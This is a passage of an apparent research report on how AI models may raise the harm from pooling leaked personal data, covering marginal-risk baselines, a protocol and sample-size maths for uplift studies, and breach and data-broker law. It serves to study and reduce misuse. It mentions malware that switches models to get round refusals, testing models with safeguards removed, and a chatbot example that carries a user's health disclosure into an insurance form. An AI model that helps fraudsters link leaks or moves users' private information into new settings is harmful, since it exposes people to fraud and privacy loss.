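value × (success probability with pooled leaks − success probability with one leak) > extra cost of pooling.

Suppose a fraudster would gain $50 from successfully defrauding Joan, and reading her other leaks would raise the chance of success from 1% to 3%. Pooling her leaks would then bring in an extra $1 on average. At the prices assumed earlier for reading an infostealer log, this would cost $2 with a person and two cents with a model, so pooling is profitable only with the model. Thousands of people in Joan's position could then face attacks that draw on all their leaks instead of one, which would appear in the four cells as aggregation uplift.

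If a breach search service can already join the leaks for almost nothing, both attackers would pool them, so the model would add no uplift by making pooling cheaper.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Researchers who assess AI misuse usually ask about marginal risk, which is the risk a technology adds to what already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed an influential framework for models that anyone can download. They compare the risk from these models with the risk from closed models or older technology such as web search. Their six steps can be applied to Joan's case like this:

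1. **Identify the threat.** A fraudster with several leaks rings accounts staff to obtain payments.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Conventional tools produce three victims per 1,000 from pooled leaks.
3. **Describe existing defences.** Some firms require a second person to approve large payments.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** With a model, the number of victims rises to nine.
5. **Consider how easily people could defend themselves.** Ringing suppliers back might prevent most of the fraud.
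6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** These include the fraudster's budget and what counts as one leak.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but that it can't show an increase in risk on its own.

In the four-cell example, the marginal risk of the model is six victims per 1,000 for an attacker with pooled leaks. Aggregation uplift is the three of those six that depend on pooling. A policymaker deciding whether to restrict a model would care about all six, while someone deciding whether to keep two databases apart would care more about what pooling adds.

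Later work has tried to quantify marginal risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk if attackers get no significant benefit from AI, then the increase if they all make full use of it. Its scenarios include phishing and data theft with purchased passwords. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the baseline estimates come from past frequencies, incident reports and expert judgment. An evaluator could build one such model for a single leak and another for pooled leaks, which would give rough figures for cells that nobody can test directly.

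The choice of baseline has become contentious. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews AI developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether to compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Suppose conventional tools produce three victims per 1,000 from pooled leaks, and three successive models produce five, seven and nine. Each model adds only two victims per 1,000 to the previous figure, but the last model adds six compared with conventional tools. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk climbs undetected because the baseline keeps moving.

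Some companies have a practical reason to prefer the moving baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that some safety frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The company can argue that its own model then adds little risk. That may be true of one company's decision, but if several companies reason this way, fraudsters could have several poorly protected models to choose from.

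Aggregation uplift avoids this problem because its definition excludes language models from the conventional baseline. Keeping them out is becoming harder, since many search engines and office programs now include one. An evaluator therefore needs a fixed list of permitted tools, with versions and dates, and must reuse it when testing the next model.

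## Designing a test that is valid and does no harm

To fill the four cells, an evaluator needs an uplift study that varies both the number of leaks and access to a model. Such a study is hard to run because the evaluator must know the right answers to count successes, and can't simply hand stolen records to volunteers.

### What current studies leave out

Biology is the most common subject of uplift studies. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies and discussed 16 studies with them. Six were about biology, and the others covered software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine, social science and other fields the paper doesn't name. The named fields don't include fraud or profiling. The researchers behind three of the studies didn't expect to publish them, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained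 that developers' reports on their models often omit whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One study had only eight participants and another had only ten. A third reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.53-fold. A ratio like that compares two cells, so it couldn't show aggregation uplift even if the task were fraud.

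Organisations also define "uplift" differently, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). RAND has used the term for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, and Britain's AI Safety Institute has used it for help with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human participants.

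The main studies of linking, profiling and phishing each leave part of the four-cell table empty. Lermen and colleagues varied the tools, as did Chen and colleagues, but neither group compared one source with several. Francia and colleagues varied the amount of detail, but a model wrote every message. Martens and colleagues pooled imitation leaks without using a model. None of these studies crossed pooled leaked data with access to a model, though someone else may have run such an experiment.

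The closest is the Braunschweig phishing experiment by Czybik and colleagues, which had personalised and generic messages instead of pooled and single leaks. These are the click rates among people with public information:

| | Written by a person | Written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| Personalised message | 24.2% | 10.4% |

Applying the uplift formula gives (10.4 − 24.2) − (6.8 − 4.9) = −15.7 percentage points. By this calculation, the model made personal information much less useful. But handwritten messages cost much more than model-written ones. If the writer earns $12 an hour, $140 would pay for 100 handwritten messages, which would get about 24 clicks, or some 4,700 model-written messages, which would get nearly 490. The sign of the result therefore depends on whether the evaluator fixes the number of messages or the budget.

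### The protocol

A test of aggregation uplift could follow these steps:

1. **Choose one harm and one attacker.** For example, a fraudster with three leaks and eight hours wants to find out who at a firm can approve payments, and how to reach them.
2. **Build the sources.** The evaluator creates the leaks together with a list of correct answers. Some people should appear in only one leak, so that "no match" is sometimes right.
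3. **Fix the tools and the budget.** Everyone gets the same time, money and conventional software. Half the participants also get a particular version of a model.
4. **Assign participants to the four cells at random.** Those with one leak get the most useful one.
5. **Score the answers blind.** The graders don't know which cell an answer came from.
6. **Report all four results, the uplift and its margin of error.**

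The evaluator should publish the plan before recruiting anyone, so that nobody can switch to a more flattering outcome later. For blind scoring, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends shuffling the answers, removing identifying marks and having more than one person grade them. Graders could still recognise a model's prose, so the evaluator may need to rewrite the answers in a standard form. Agreement between graders should be at least 0.70, where 1 is perfect.

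The same guidelines include a template for reporting results. With invented figures, it might read: "Among 500 computing students with eight hours each, access to the model, compared with search software, raised the share of important files found by 10 percentage points more with three leaks than with one (95% confidence interval 3 to 17)." A claim that doesn't fit the template probably goes beyond what the experiment tested.

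### What to count at each stage

A single measure of success would hide where the model helped, so each stage needs its own:

| Stage | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Correct links, with wrong links reported beside them | The shop's customer is the J. Tranter in accounts |
| Inference | New true facts that no single record states | The owner of this mobile number handles invoices |
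| Sorting | Share of high-value records found per hour | 8 of 20 planted memos in the first hour is 40% |
| Attack | Success in a simulation that the targets have agreed to | The person playing Joan approves a false payment |

When scoring inference, the evaluator should list the possible facts in advance, so that splitting one fact into three doesn't raise the score. Participants should still be free to give any answer. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) warns that a multiple-choice test is easy to score but doesn't measure what a model could infer without the choices.

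The last stage is the hardest to test safely. Francia and colleagues asked people what they would do rather than sending the messages to real inboxes, because messages naming coworkers and shared projects could have harmed people who had never agreed to take part. They also told participants not to supply anything confidential.

Czybik and colleagues measured real clicks by making their experiment part of the university's regular phishing training. They worked with its data protection and security offices, read every message before sending it, and removed four with unsuitable content. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining how to recognise phishing. The researchers analysed the clicks only as group totals and told all staff about the exercise afterwards.

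A simulation of payment fraud could avoid real personal data. Volunteers would play accounts clerks at an invented firm, with a manager, suppliers and invoices to process. Some of their calls and emails would come from participants in the four cells. The volunteers would know that some messages might be fraudulent, but not which ones. They would have no real money to lose, so the success rate might be wrong, but the evaluator could still compare the cells.

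### Sources of known answers

Researchers have found four main ways to obtain personal data with known correct answers. Each has a bias that could make attacks look easier or harder than they are.

| Source | How researchers know the answers | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting volunteers | The volunteers check the results | People with something to hide may not volunteer |
| Named accounts with identifiers removed | The owner had publicly linked the accounts | The owner wasn't trying to stay anonymous |
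| One person's history split in two | Both halves come from the same account | The halves are more alike than two real accounts |
| Synthetic people | The researchers invented them | The invented lives may be too tidy or stereotyped |

Only volunteers can confirm facts that aren't public. Chen and colleagues recruited the first 30 by emailing randomly selected authors from a computer science conference. They chose academics because so much about them is online, and they describe this as a worst case. The sample is suitable for testing the most a model can find, but not for estimating the risk to someone like Joan.

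Removing identifiers from named accounts provides more test subjects, but the researchers have to decide what to remove. Leaving in the title of someone's only book makes the task trivial, while removing every employer and town may make it harder than a real case. Lermen and colleagues removed personal links and usernames but kept institutions and the names of people the user knew. They acknowledge that attacks on these accounts may find more matches than attacks on people who hide their identity.

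Splitting each person's posting history in two gives a test with known correct matches for thousands of people. Lermen and colleagues left a year's gap between the halves, which stopped a model from matching them just because both discussed the same week's news. They also excluded people who posted too little. The two halves still share one person's public manner, whereas someone with a secret second account may use it to discuss different things.

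The research can't harm invented people, and a model can't remember them from training if their data is new. SynthPAI, the best-known dataset of this kind, consists of comments that language models wrote while playing such people. But if one model makes its nurses female and its bankers rich, another model trained on similar text may guess their sex and income correctly without reading much. Human participants would seem worse by comparison, and the measured uplift would be too high. Drawing each character's traits at random from census figures would make such guesses less useful.

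No single source of test data is enough. Synthetic people are best for the main experiment because the evaluator can put the same person's data in one leak or several. A smaller test on consenting volunteers could then check whether the results hold for real people.

### Using stolen data, or imitating it

Real leaks would be the most realistic test material, and researchers do use them. *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) reviewed more than 20 papers based on such data. Few mentioned ethics board approval, and many did not identify the potential harms or even the benefits of the work.

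Researchers sometimes argue that using leaked data is acceptable because anyone can download it. Data & Society's *The Ethics of Using Hacked Data* describes two colleagues who disagreed about using 15 gigabytes of data stolen from Patreon, a website where fans pay artists and writers. One compared the files to a newspaper archive, and the other objected that using them would fail several ethical standards. Both wanted only information that had been public before the hack, so theirs is an easier case than Joan's staff list.

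Being lawful doesn't make a study of leaked data ethical either. *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (2021) accepts that studies of sexual behaviour using data from Ashley Madison, a dating site, appear lawful, because the researchers had no part in the hack and the data was publicly available. But it argues that research integrity requires more than obeying the law. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes a harder case, in which stolen job applications could show whether a company's software is biased. The researchers can study the data against the wishes of many applicants, or do nothing.

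A stronger justification is that the research serves the public and can't be done any other way. *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (2023) used a leaked customer list to contact cryptocurrency owners affected by a breach, arguing that there was no other way to reach enough of them. The study also restricted how the list was stored, to reduce the risk of leaking it again.

Researchers can't as easily argue that an experiment on aggregation needs real leaks. Pooling them would create new profiles that somebody could steal. The leaks also don't show which records belong to the same person. To find out whether the J. Tranter on the staff list is the shop's customer, a researcher would have to ring Joan and explain why they had both records. Volunteers could supply their own leaked records, but a staff list or an email archive would also expose colleagues who hadn't agreed.

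Fake leaks can replace real ones if they are equally hard to use. They need misspellings, missing fields, strangers' passwords, out-of-date managers' names, and relatives who share an initial. Lermen and colleagues say it isn't clear how to construct realistic synthetic data for testing whether a model can identify people. Documents are probably harder to fake than tables. A model that writes all 40,000 files may state each important fact too plainly. In a real office, the only trace of a fact might be half a sentence in a reply about something else.

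An organisation that already holds leaked data lawfully could help check whether the fake leaks are realistic without showing anyone the real records. It could run a standard matching program on real leaks and publish only totals, such as the share of rows that match. If the same program matched a far larger share of rows in the fake leaks, they would be too clean. Until someone does this, an evaluator could build tidy, average and messy versions of the same fake leaks. If the uplift is positive in all three, the exact level of mess matters less.

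### Threats to validity and their remedies

A weak conventional baseline is the easiest way to exaggerate uplift. Tests using doctoral students with 18 minutes each, or a matching method that suits the data badly, show little about what an experienced fraudster could do. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparisons between people and AI need better human baselines and fuller reporting. The evaluator should hire professional investigators, let them practise, pay them according to results, and give them the best specialised software. For example, *Beyond Data Privacy* notes that PIGEON, a program built to work out where a photograph was taken, does this better than leading general-purpose models.

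The baseline can also be too strong if its participants secretly use a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests on chemical and biological threats, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use chatbots after hours. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested restricted laptops and an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to cheating without penalty. Dropping participants who cheated might remove the most determined people from one group, so the main analysis should keep everyone in their assigned cell. A second analysis can leave out those who cheated.

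A model may succeed because it memorized facts about a person during training. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking five models for facts without giving them web access. Four got none right and the fifth got only 7% right, so memory explains little of their agent's success. But some models in Wen and Li's test could name people from memory. The best remedy is to test with newly invented people. With real people, the evaluator should first check which facts the model can give without the leaks, and not count those as new.

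Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the model Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of requests without web access and none with it, so a refusal rate applies only to the set-up tested. It also matters less if a criminal can switch models, as the VOLTA malware does automatically. The evaluator should report results for the model as released to the public, counting refusals as failures, and for a version without safeguards, which the developer could provide under supervision. The first result indicates the present risk from that model, and comparing it with the second shows how much that risk depends on the safeguards.

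An evaluator may credit the model with results that came from web search, a problem that Lermen and colleagues couldn't resolve in their test of an agent. To avoid this, the evaluator can save a fixed collection of web pages and give all four groups the same tool for searching it. If the model's group still finds more, a better search tool can't be the reason, but the model may be writing better queries, which the evaluator can check in the logs.

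Finally, results go out of date. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and by then the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version until a study ends. New models pose a larger problem, because a study with human participants can't be rerun as cheaply as a computer test. Participants also change as people become more skilled at using AI.

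Dividing the test into parts would help. An automated agent could repeat the linking, inference and sorting tasks on every new model within days. The two cells that use conventional tools need repeating less often, because those tools stay fixed. The evaluator should keep some of the fake leaks secret, because a model trained on published ones might have memorized the answers.

### How many participants the test needs

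Detecting aggregation uplift takes many more people than detecting that a model helps. Suppose N people are divided equally among the groups, and individual scores vary with a standard deviation of σ. The standard error, which measures how far a result is likely to be from the truth by chance, is

- for a simple difference between two cells, √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N
- for the uplift from four cells, √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

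The uplift's standard error is twice that of the simple difference because each cell has half as many people and there are four uncertain averages instead of two. Halving the error requires four times as many people. If the uplift is also half the size of the simple difference, the error has to be halved again, which requires 16 times as many people in total. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains this calculation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a figure of about four times, which is right if the uplift is as large as the simple difference, as it would be if the model helped only people with pooled leaks.

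Tests are usually designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. This requires the effect to be 2.8 times its standard error. The table applies that rule to three outcomes, using invented figures. Those for money lost come from the four-cell example of 1,000 people in Joan's position, and the click rates are close to those at Braunschweig.

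| Outcome | Effect of the model with one leak | Effect of the model with pooled leaks | People needed for the simple difference with pooled leaks | People needed for the uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of important files found (σ = 20 points) | +10 points | +20 points | 32 | 500 |
| Clicks on a message | 6% to 8% | 7% to 11% | 1,600 | 23,000 |
| People who lose money, per 1,000 | 1 to 4 | 3 to 9 | 5,200 | 59,000 |

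In the last two rows, the ratio is a little below 16 because the one-leak cells vary less. A phishing test would need about three times as many people as TU Braunschweig employs, so the uplift is much easier to measure in the earlier stages. Even 500 may be too few, because *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter 0.5% limit on false alarms for new claims about AI, which would raise the number to about 850.

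The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. Given the file-finding figures above, a study of that size would have a 96% chance of detecting that the model helps with pooled leaks, but only a 26% chance of detecting the uplift. A small study can also overestimate the effects it does find, because only an unusually high estimate will be statistically significant. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* gives an example with a 10% chance of detection, in which the significant results average more than three times the true effect.

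The test would need fewer people if each person worked in all four cells, with a different invented firm each time. This removes much of the variation between skilled and unskilled people. If a person's scores in different cells correlate at 0.5, 63 people would be enough instead of 500. Francia and colleagues similarly asked everyone to rate messages at all four levels of detail. The drawback is that people learn. Someone who has watched a model search for payment limits will know what to look for in the next session, when they work without a model. Varying the order spreads this effect across the cells but doesn't remove it.

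An automated agent can work through thousands of cases, but running it 100 times on one invented firm doesn't provide 100 independent results. The firm may have an unusually clear memo about payments, which would affect every run. The evaluator therefore needs many firms, and the sample size is the number of firms.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that no objective method gives the best size for a study, and that researchers should prioritize understanding how uplift works and how different people use AI over statistical power. It still prefers large studies where possible, since they capture more of the ways people and models interact. A study of 20 people searching Joan's employer's files would be too small to measure the uplift reliably, but it could show whether the model found her by understanding a colleague's offer of a lift home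 or by matching a phone number that a script would also have found.

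## How breach and data law treats combined records

A researcher can combine several invented leaks and measure what they reveal together, but a company that has just lost a customer table usually knows only what that table contained. It has only days or weeks to decide whether to tell anyone, and under most breach laws it assesses that table alone. A few other laws take into account how much data someone has gathered or which kinds they have combined, but legislators wrote these laws for companies that trade in data rather than for thieves.

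### A list of items or a test of risk

Every American state has a breach notification law, and most of these laws cover only listed types of data. California passed the first in 2002. It now requires a business to notify people if somebody has obtained their names together with a listed item, such as a social security number, medical information, or a bank account number with the code needed to use it. An email address counts only if it leaks with a password or security answer that gives access to an account. Many states excuse a firm from notifying people if it investigates and finds little risk of harm. But even a serious risk doesn't normally create a duty to notify if the data isn't on the list.

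The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not list specific types of data that trigger breach notification. Article 33 requires a firm to notify the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected if the risk is likely to be high.

Suppose an online garden centre sells to customers in California and Ireland, and a thief copies the email addresses and order histories of 50,000 of them. The file has no names, passwords or card numbers, but an earlier leak from another company may include some of these details for the same people.

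| What an earlier leak adds | California | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No notice | Probably tell the regulator but not the customers |
| Names and mobile numbers | No notice | Tell the regulator and perhaps the customers |
| Names, mobile numbers and old passwords | No notice | Tell the regulator and probably the customers |

A fraudster who matches a garden centre's leaked orders to names and phone numbers from another company's breach can ring a customer about the greenhouse she ordered on Tuesday. The garden centre still doesn't have to notify her under California law, because it hasn't lost any of the types of data on the state's breach notification list. The other company may have had to warn people about their passwords, but nobody has to warn them about the orders that would make the call convincing.

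The GDPR results depend on judgment, and a cautious firm might notify everyone in all three cases. The 2023 guidelines on breach notification from the European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators, support taking earlier leaks into account. The Board tells firms to consider what other information about a person may already be available, and notes that a combination of personal data is usually more sensitive than a single item. In one of its examples, a list of customers who receive regular deliveries is fairly harmless, but a list of those who have paused deliveries for a holiday would be useful to criminals.

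The guidelines don't explain how a firm should find out what data other firms have lost. It could look up a sample of its customers in Have I Been Pwned, which also lists the types of data in each breach. Many would probably be there, since 91% of the addresses in Synthient's infostealer logs already were. Those addresses came largely from infected computers, so the share among garden-centre customers may be lower, but a firm would still usually be wrong to assume that its customers have never been in a leak.

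New Jersey's breach law goes a little further than listing types of personal information. It also treats separated data as personal information if the pieces would qualify once linked and the intruder also got the means to link them. This covers the theft of a table of names, a table of account numbers and the key that connects them, but it doesn't clearly cover the theft of the two tables by someone who already has the key from another leak.

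### Fewer reports under the EU's proposed changes

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR's rule on reporting data breaches to regulators. Firms must currently report a breach unless it is unlikely to cause a risk, but under the proposal they would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so (LexBlog, 2025). According to Clifford Chance's *EDPB and EDPS opine on bold changes* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities support both changes but object to other parts of the package.

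The member states' draft position, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), keeps the higher threshold and the longer deadline. Its stated aim is to reduce the burden on firms while still giving regulators the information they need. The member states agreed their final position in October, but talks can't begin until the Parliament has agreed its own. As of November, nobody's rights or obligations had changed, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026).

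If the proposal becomes law, it will matter much more whether the garden centre considers earlier leaks. Today the regulator would probably hear about the breach either way. Under the new threshold, a firm that looked only at its own file could reasonably conclude that the risk wasn't high and tell nobody. It would still have to keep an internal record, which the regulator could ask to see.

Some information about combinations would be lost as a result, though less than one might expect. A breach report has to give the kinds of data and the approximate numbers of people and records, but it doesn't name the people. A regulator with reports from the garden centre and a phone shop could see that the two leaks would complement each other, but not that the same customer was in both.

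The draft could also allow combinations to be dealt with in advance. The European Data Protection Board would list the circumstances that are likely to cause a high risk and, separately, those that aren't, and would review both lists at least every three years to keep up with new threats. Putting "contact details with recent purchases" on the first list would mean firms didn't have to investigate other firms' leaks. But if "email addresses without passwords" went on the second, leaks like the garden centre's might go unreported, whatever other data criminals already had.

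The Commission also proposed a more significant change, under which information would not count as personal data for a company that can't identify the person, even if a later recipient can. A firm that stored order histories under code numbers might then have had no duty to report losing them, even though a thief could use a second leak to match the codes to names. The member states rejected this change and kept the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

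### When a victim can sue

Victims can also sue, but in an American federal court they must show that they suffered a concrete injury and that it is fairly traceable to the defendant. Both are harder to show when leaks become harmful only in combination.

The leading case on injury, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), involved careless record linkage. TransUnion, a credit bureau, compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and flagged anyone whose name matched. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of flag. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the 1,853 people whose flagged reports had gone to businesses could claim damages for TransUnion's carelessness. The other 6,332 could not, because the false flags had stayed in TransUnion's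 files. The Court held that a risk of future harm might justify an order to prevent it, but was not enough on its own for damages.

Someone whose leaked records nobody has yet combined looks a lot like one of the 6,332. Appeals courts have nevertheless let many breach victims sue, particularly when criminals have published or misused very sensitive data:

- In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), an extortion gang had published a former employee's social security number and bank details. She could sue before anyone had defrauded her, partly because she had already spent time and money protecting herself.
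- In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), the court compared the exposure of a name and social security number to the old legal wrong of publicising private facts.
- In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025), people whose driving-licence numbers had turned up on the dark web could sue, while those whose numbers had not could not.

These courts judged how sensitive the stolen data was largely from what the defendant itself had lost. A garden-centre customer would have a weak case under that approach. The customer would need to persuade a judge that an order history is dangerous when combined with data other companies leaked, and probably that somebody had already combined them.

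An injury is easier to trace when it comes from one breach with clear dates. In *Green-Cooper v. Brinker International* (2023), hackers had stolen card details from a restaurant chain. Two of the three named plaintiffs couldn't connect their losses to the breach because they had eaten at their branches outside the dates when those branches were affected.

When someone's data has leaked in more than one breach, a company sued over one breach can blame another. In *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus* (2015), the retailer argued that its customers' card details might have leaked from another shop. The appeals court said this possibility didn't stop the customers from suing, and that the retailer might have to prove it was not the source. The judges drew on an old case about two hunters who fired at the same time and hit a third person. Nobody could tell whose shot had caused the injury, so the court made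 each hunter prove that his had not.

A fraudster who combines leaks may need all of them. Suppose Joan Tranter loses £3,000 to a caller who used her mobile number, her manager's name and her old password. If each fact was in only one leak and the caller needed all three, each leak was a necessary cause of the loss. A court could then hold every careless company responsible and decide how to divide the damages among them.

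But suppose her mobile number had leaked from four companies. If any one of them had kept it secure, the caller could still have got it from another. If all four are equally likely to have been the source, the chance that it was any particular company is 25%, while a claimant normally has to show that her claim is more likely than not to be true. Joan could be certain that the fraudster got her number from one of the four and still be unable to win against any of them, unless a court shifted the burden of proof as in the hunters' case. Criminals make this worse by merging old files without recording where each row came from, and a model that condenses the rows into a profile could remove any remaining clues.

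European law defines injury more broadly. In 2023, the EU's top court held in a case about Bulgaria's tax agency that fear of misuse after a breach can itself count as damage. Claimants still have to show that the defendant's violation caused the damage.

### Rules that count people and combinations

Some duties under breach laws depend on how many people are affected. In California, a business that notifies more than 500 residents must also send a copy of the notice to the attorney general. The number affects who hears about the breach, but it doesn't make the data any more sensitive in law.

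The clearest rule on volume comes from the US Justice Department. Its rule, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), bans or restricts deals that would give China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule* and Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for “bulk data”* summarise the thresholds:

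| Type of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a social security number | 100,000 people |

The rule accounts for combination in three ways. It applies even to anonymised or encrypted data, so a seller can't escape it by removing names that a buyer might restore. It also adds together all deals in the past 12 months between the same American seller and the same foreign buyer, according to the definition of "bulk" in CustomsMobile's *§ 202.205* (2025). Finally, when a dataset mixes several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. Health records on 1,500 people would normally be well under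 the limit, but adding the precise location of each person's phone lowers the limit to 1,000, which puts the file over it.

Adding together only the deals between the same seller and buyer leaves a gap. If a company sells a buyer health records on 6,000 people in March and on 5,000 others in September, the total of 11,000 is over the limit. If the buyer gets the same records from two companies, one supplying the 6,000 and the other the 5,000, neither company is over it.

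The rule wouldn't protect Joan even if she were American. It deliberately excludes names linked only to contact details, such as addresses and phone numbers, and it has no category for shopping or job titles. It also covers deals, not theft. Still, it shows that legislators and officials can write a workable rule about combined data. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but a company can check whether it has reached a count of 10,000 much more easily than it can predict what a stranger will infer.

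### Data brokers and California's deletion system

Data brokers legally collect personal information from many sources, combine it and sell it. A fraudster can use a broker's file to connect two leaks, and thieves can steal the file itself. In 2024, the background-check company National Public Data admitted to a breach that exposed names, addresses and Social Security numbers it had already joined together.

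The United States has no general federal law on brokers. New Jersey became the seventh state with one in June 2026, according to Stauss and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Independence Day surprise*. California's law goes furthest in practice. Since January, its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) has let residents send one request to every registered broker, and since August brokers have had to act on those requests. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), from the state's privacy regulator, explains the process:

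1. A resident enters details such as an email address and phone number. The system turns each one into a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input.
2. Each broker downloads the codes, puts its own records into the same format and hashes them too.
3. If the codes match, the broker must delete everything it holds about that person, unless an exemption applies, and must do so again if it later collects more.
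4. If several people share the matching detail, the broker may keep their records but may no longer sell them.

This is record linkage with exact keys, so it rarely deletes a stranger's record, but it misses a record that a broker has filed under an old email address. CalPrivacy therefore encourages people to enter more identifiers, including their vehicle identification number.

More than 550,000 people, or about 1.4% of Californians, had signed up by October. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that 99% of them had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. It describes these as results from the first three months, but it was published only about two months after deletions began. The figures don't show how much data remains. Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026) explains that brokers can keep public records and information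 that people gave them directly. The law also exempts some regulated businesses, including credit bureaus for much of their data. The Telegram bot that sold personal files for $15 drew on credit-bureau data.

Other states are following parts of this model. Connecticut must have its own deletion system by July 2028, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026), and Vermont is studying one. New Jersey has banned the sale of sensitive data, even with the person's consent. It will also give brokers a reason to sell less data. From 2027, it will charge them between $5,000 and $1.5 million a year depending on how much they sell, according to Faegre Drinker's *New Jersey Enacts Sweeping Data Broker and Data Collector Registration Law* (2026).

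None of these laws can recall leaked data, because the criminals who hold it don't register as brokers. Deletion can only shrink the next leak and remove some of the records that connect old ones. It might increase aggregation uplift while reducing harm. Suppose fraudsters who have pooled leaks and a broker's file find six victims using conventional tools and nine using a model. Without the file, they find three and eight. If fraudsters with only one leak still find one and four, the uplift rises from (9 − 6) − (4 − 1) = 0 to (8 − 3) − (4 − 1) = 2, although there are fewer victims with either method. The model adds more because fraudsters can no longer buy a finished profile. Anyone who judged the deletion law by uplift alone would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

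### Compositional privacy harm

All these laws examine one breach, one sale or one company. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, argue that some harms arise only from a chain of steps, so a review of any one step will miss them. They call such a harm compositional if it meets three conditions:

1. Each step is lawful on its own.
2. Each step is necessary, so the harm would not have happened without it.
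3. The chain carries information out of the setting in which the person shared it, breaks the norms of that setting, and has a real effect on the person.

Their main example is a cancer survivor in a country where the law lets survivors withhold a past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The chatbot uses the earlier conversation to draft answers that leave out the cancer but mention regular hospital follow-ups. The insurer's software then rates the survivor as a higher risk. The law fails to protect the survivor even though the chatbot company and the insurer have each followed their own rules.

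KC and colleagues distinguish this from cumulative risk, where an inspector could find a fault in each system, as with two systems that both have weak security. They admit that their example could be challenged, because the chatbot had arguably already used the health information for an improper purpose. They describe their account as normative, so it contains no evidence of how often such harms occur.

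Leaked data fails the first condition because the theft is a crime. The definition could still cover leaks if the condition applied only to the companies that held the data. Joan's shop, her forum and her employer may all have had reasonable security, and the EU's top court has held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate. But this change loses part of the original point, which is that an inspector in the insurance example sees nothing wrong at any step. After a leak, everyone can see that something has gone wrong, and the likely mistake is to think it is minor.

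The second condition is also too strict. If Joan's mobile number is in four leaks, no single leak was necessary. Only the third condition fits unchanged, since she gave the shop her number so it could arrange deliveries.

A version for leaked data might therefore cover cases where no single leak was serious enough to require a warning or would have enabled the harm, but the leaks together did enable it. The garden-centre breach would fit this in California if the other leak held only names and phone numbers. This version describes the gap in the law quite well, but it doesn't settle who should be responsible. KC and colleagues want responsibility to follow each actor's part in moving the information, but the actor who did most to combine leaked data is a criminal whom nobody may ever find.

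### The case against wider duties

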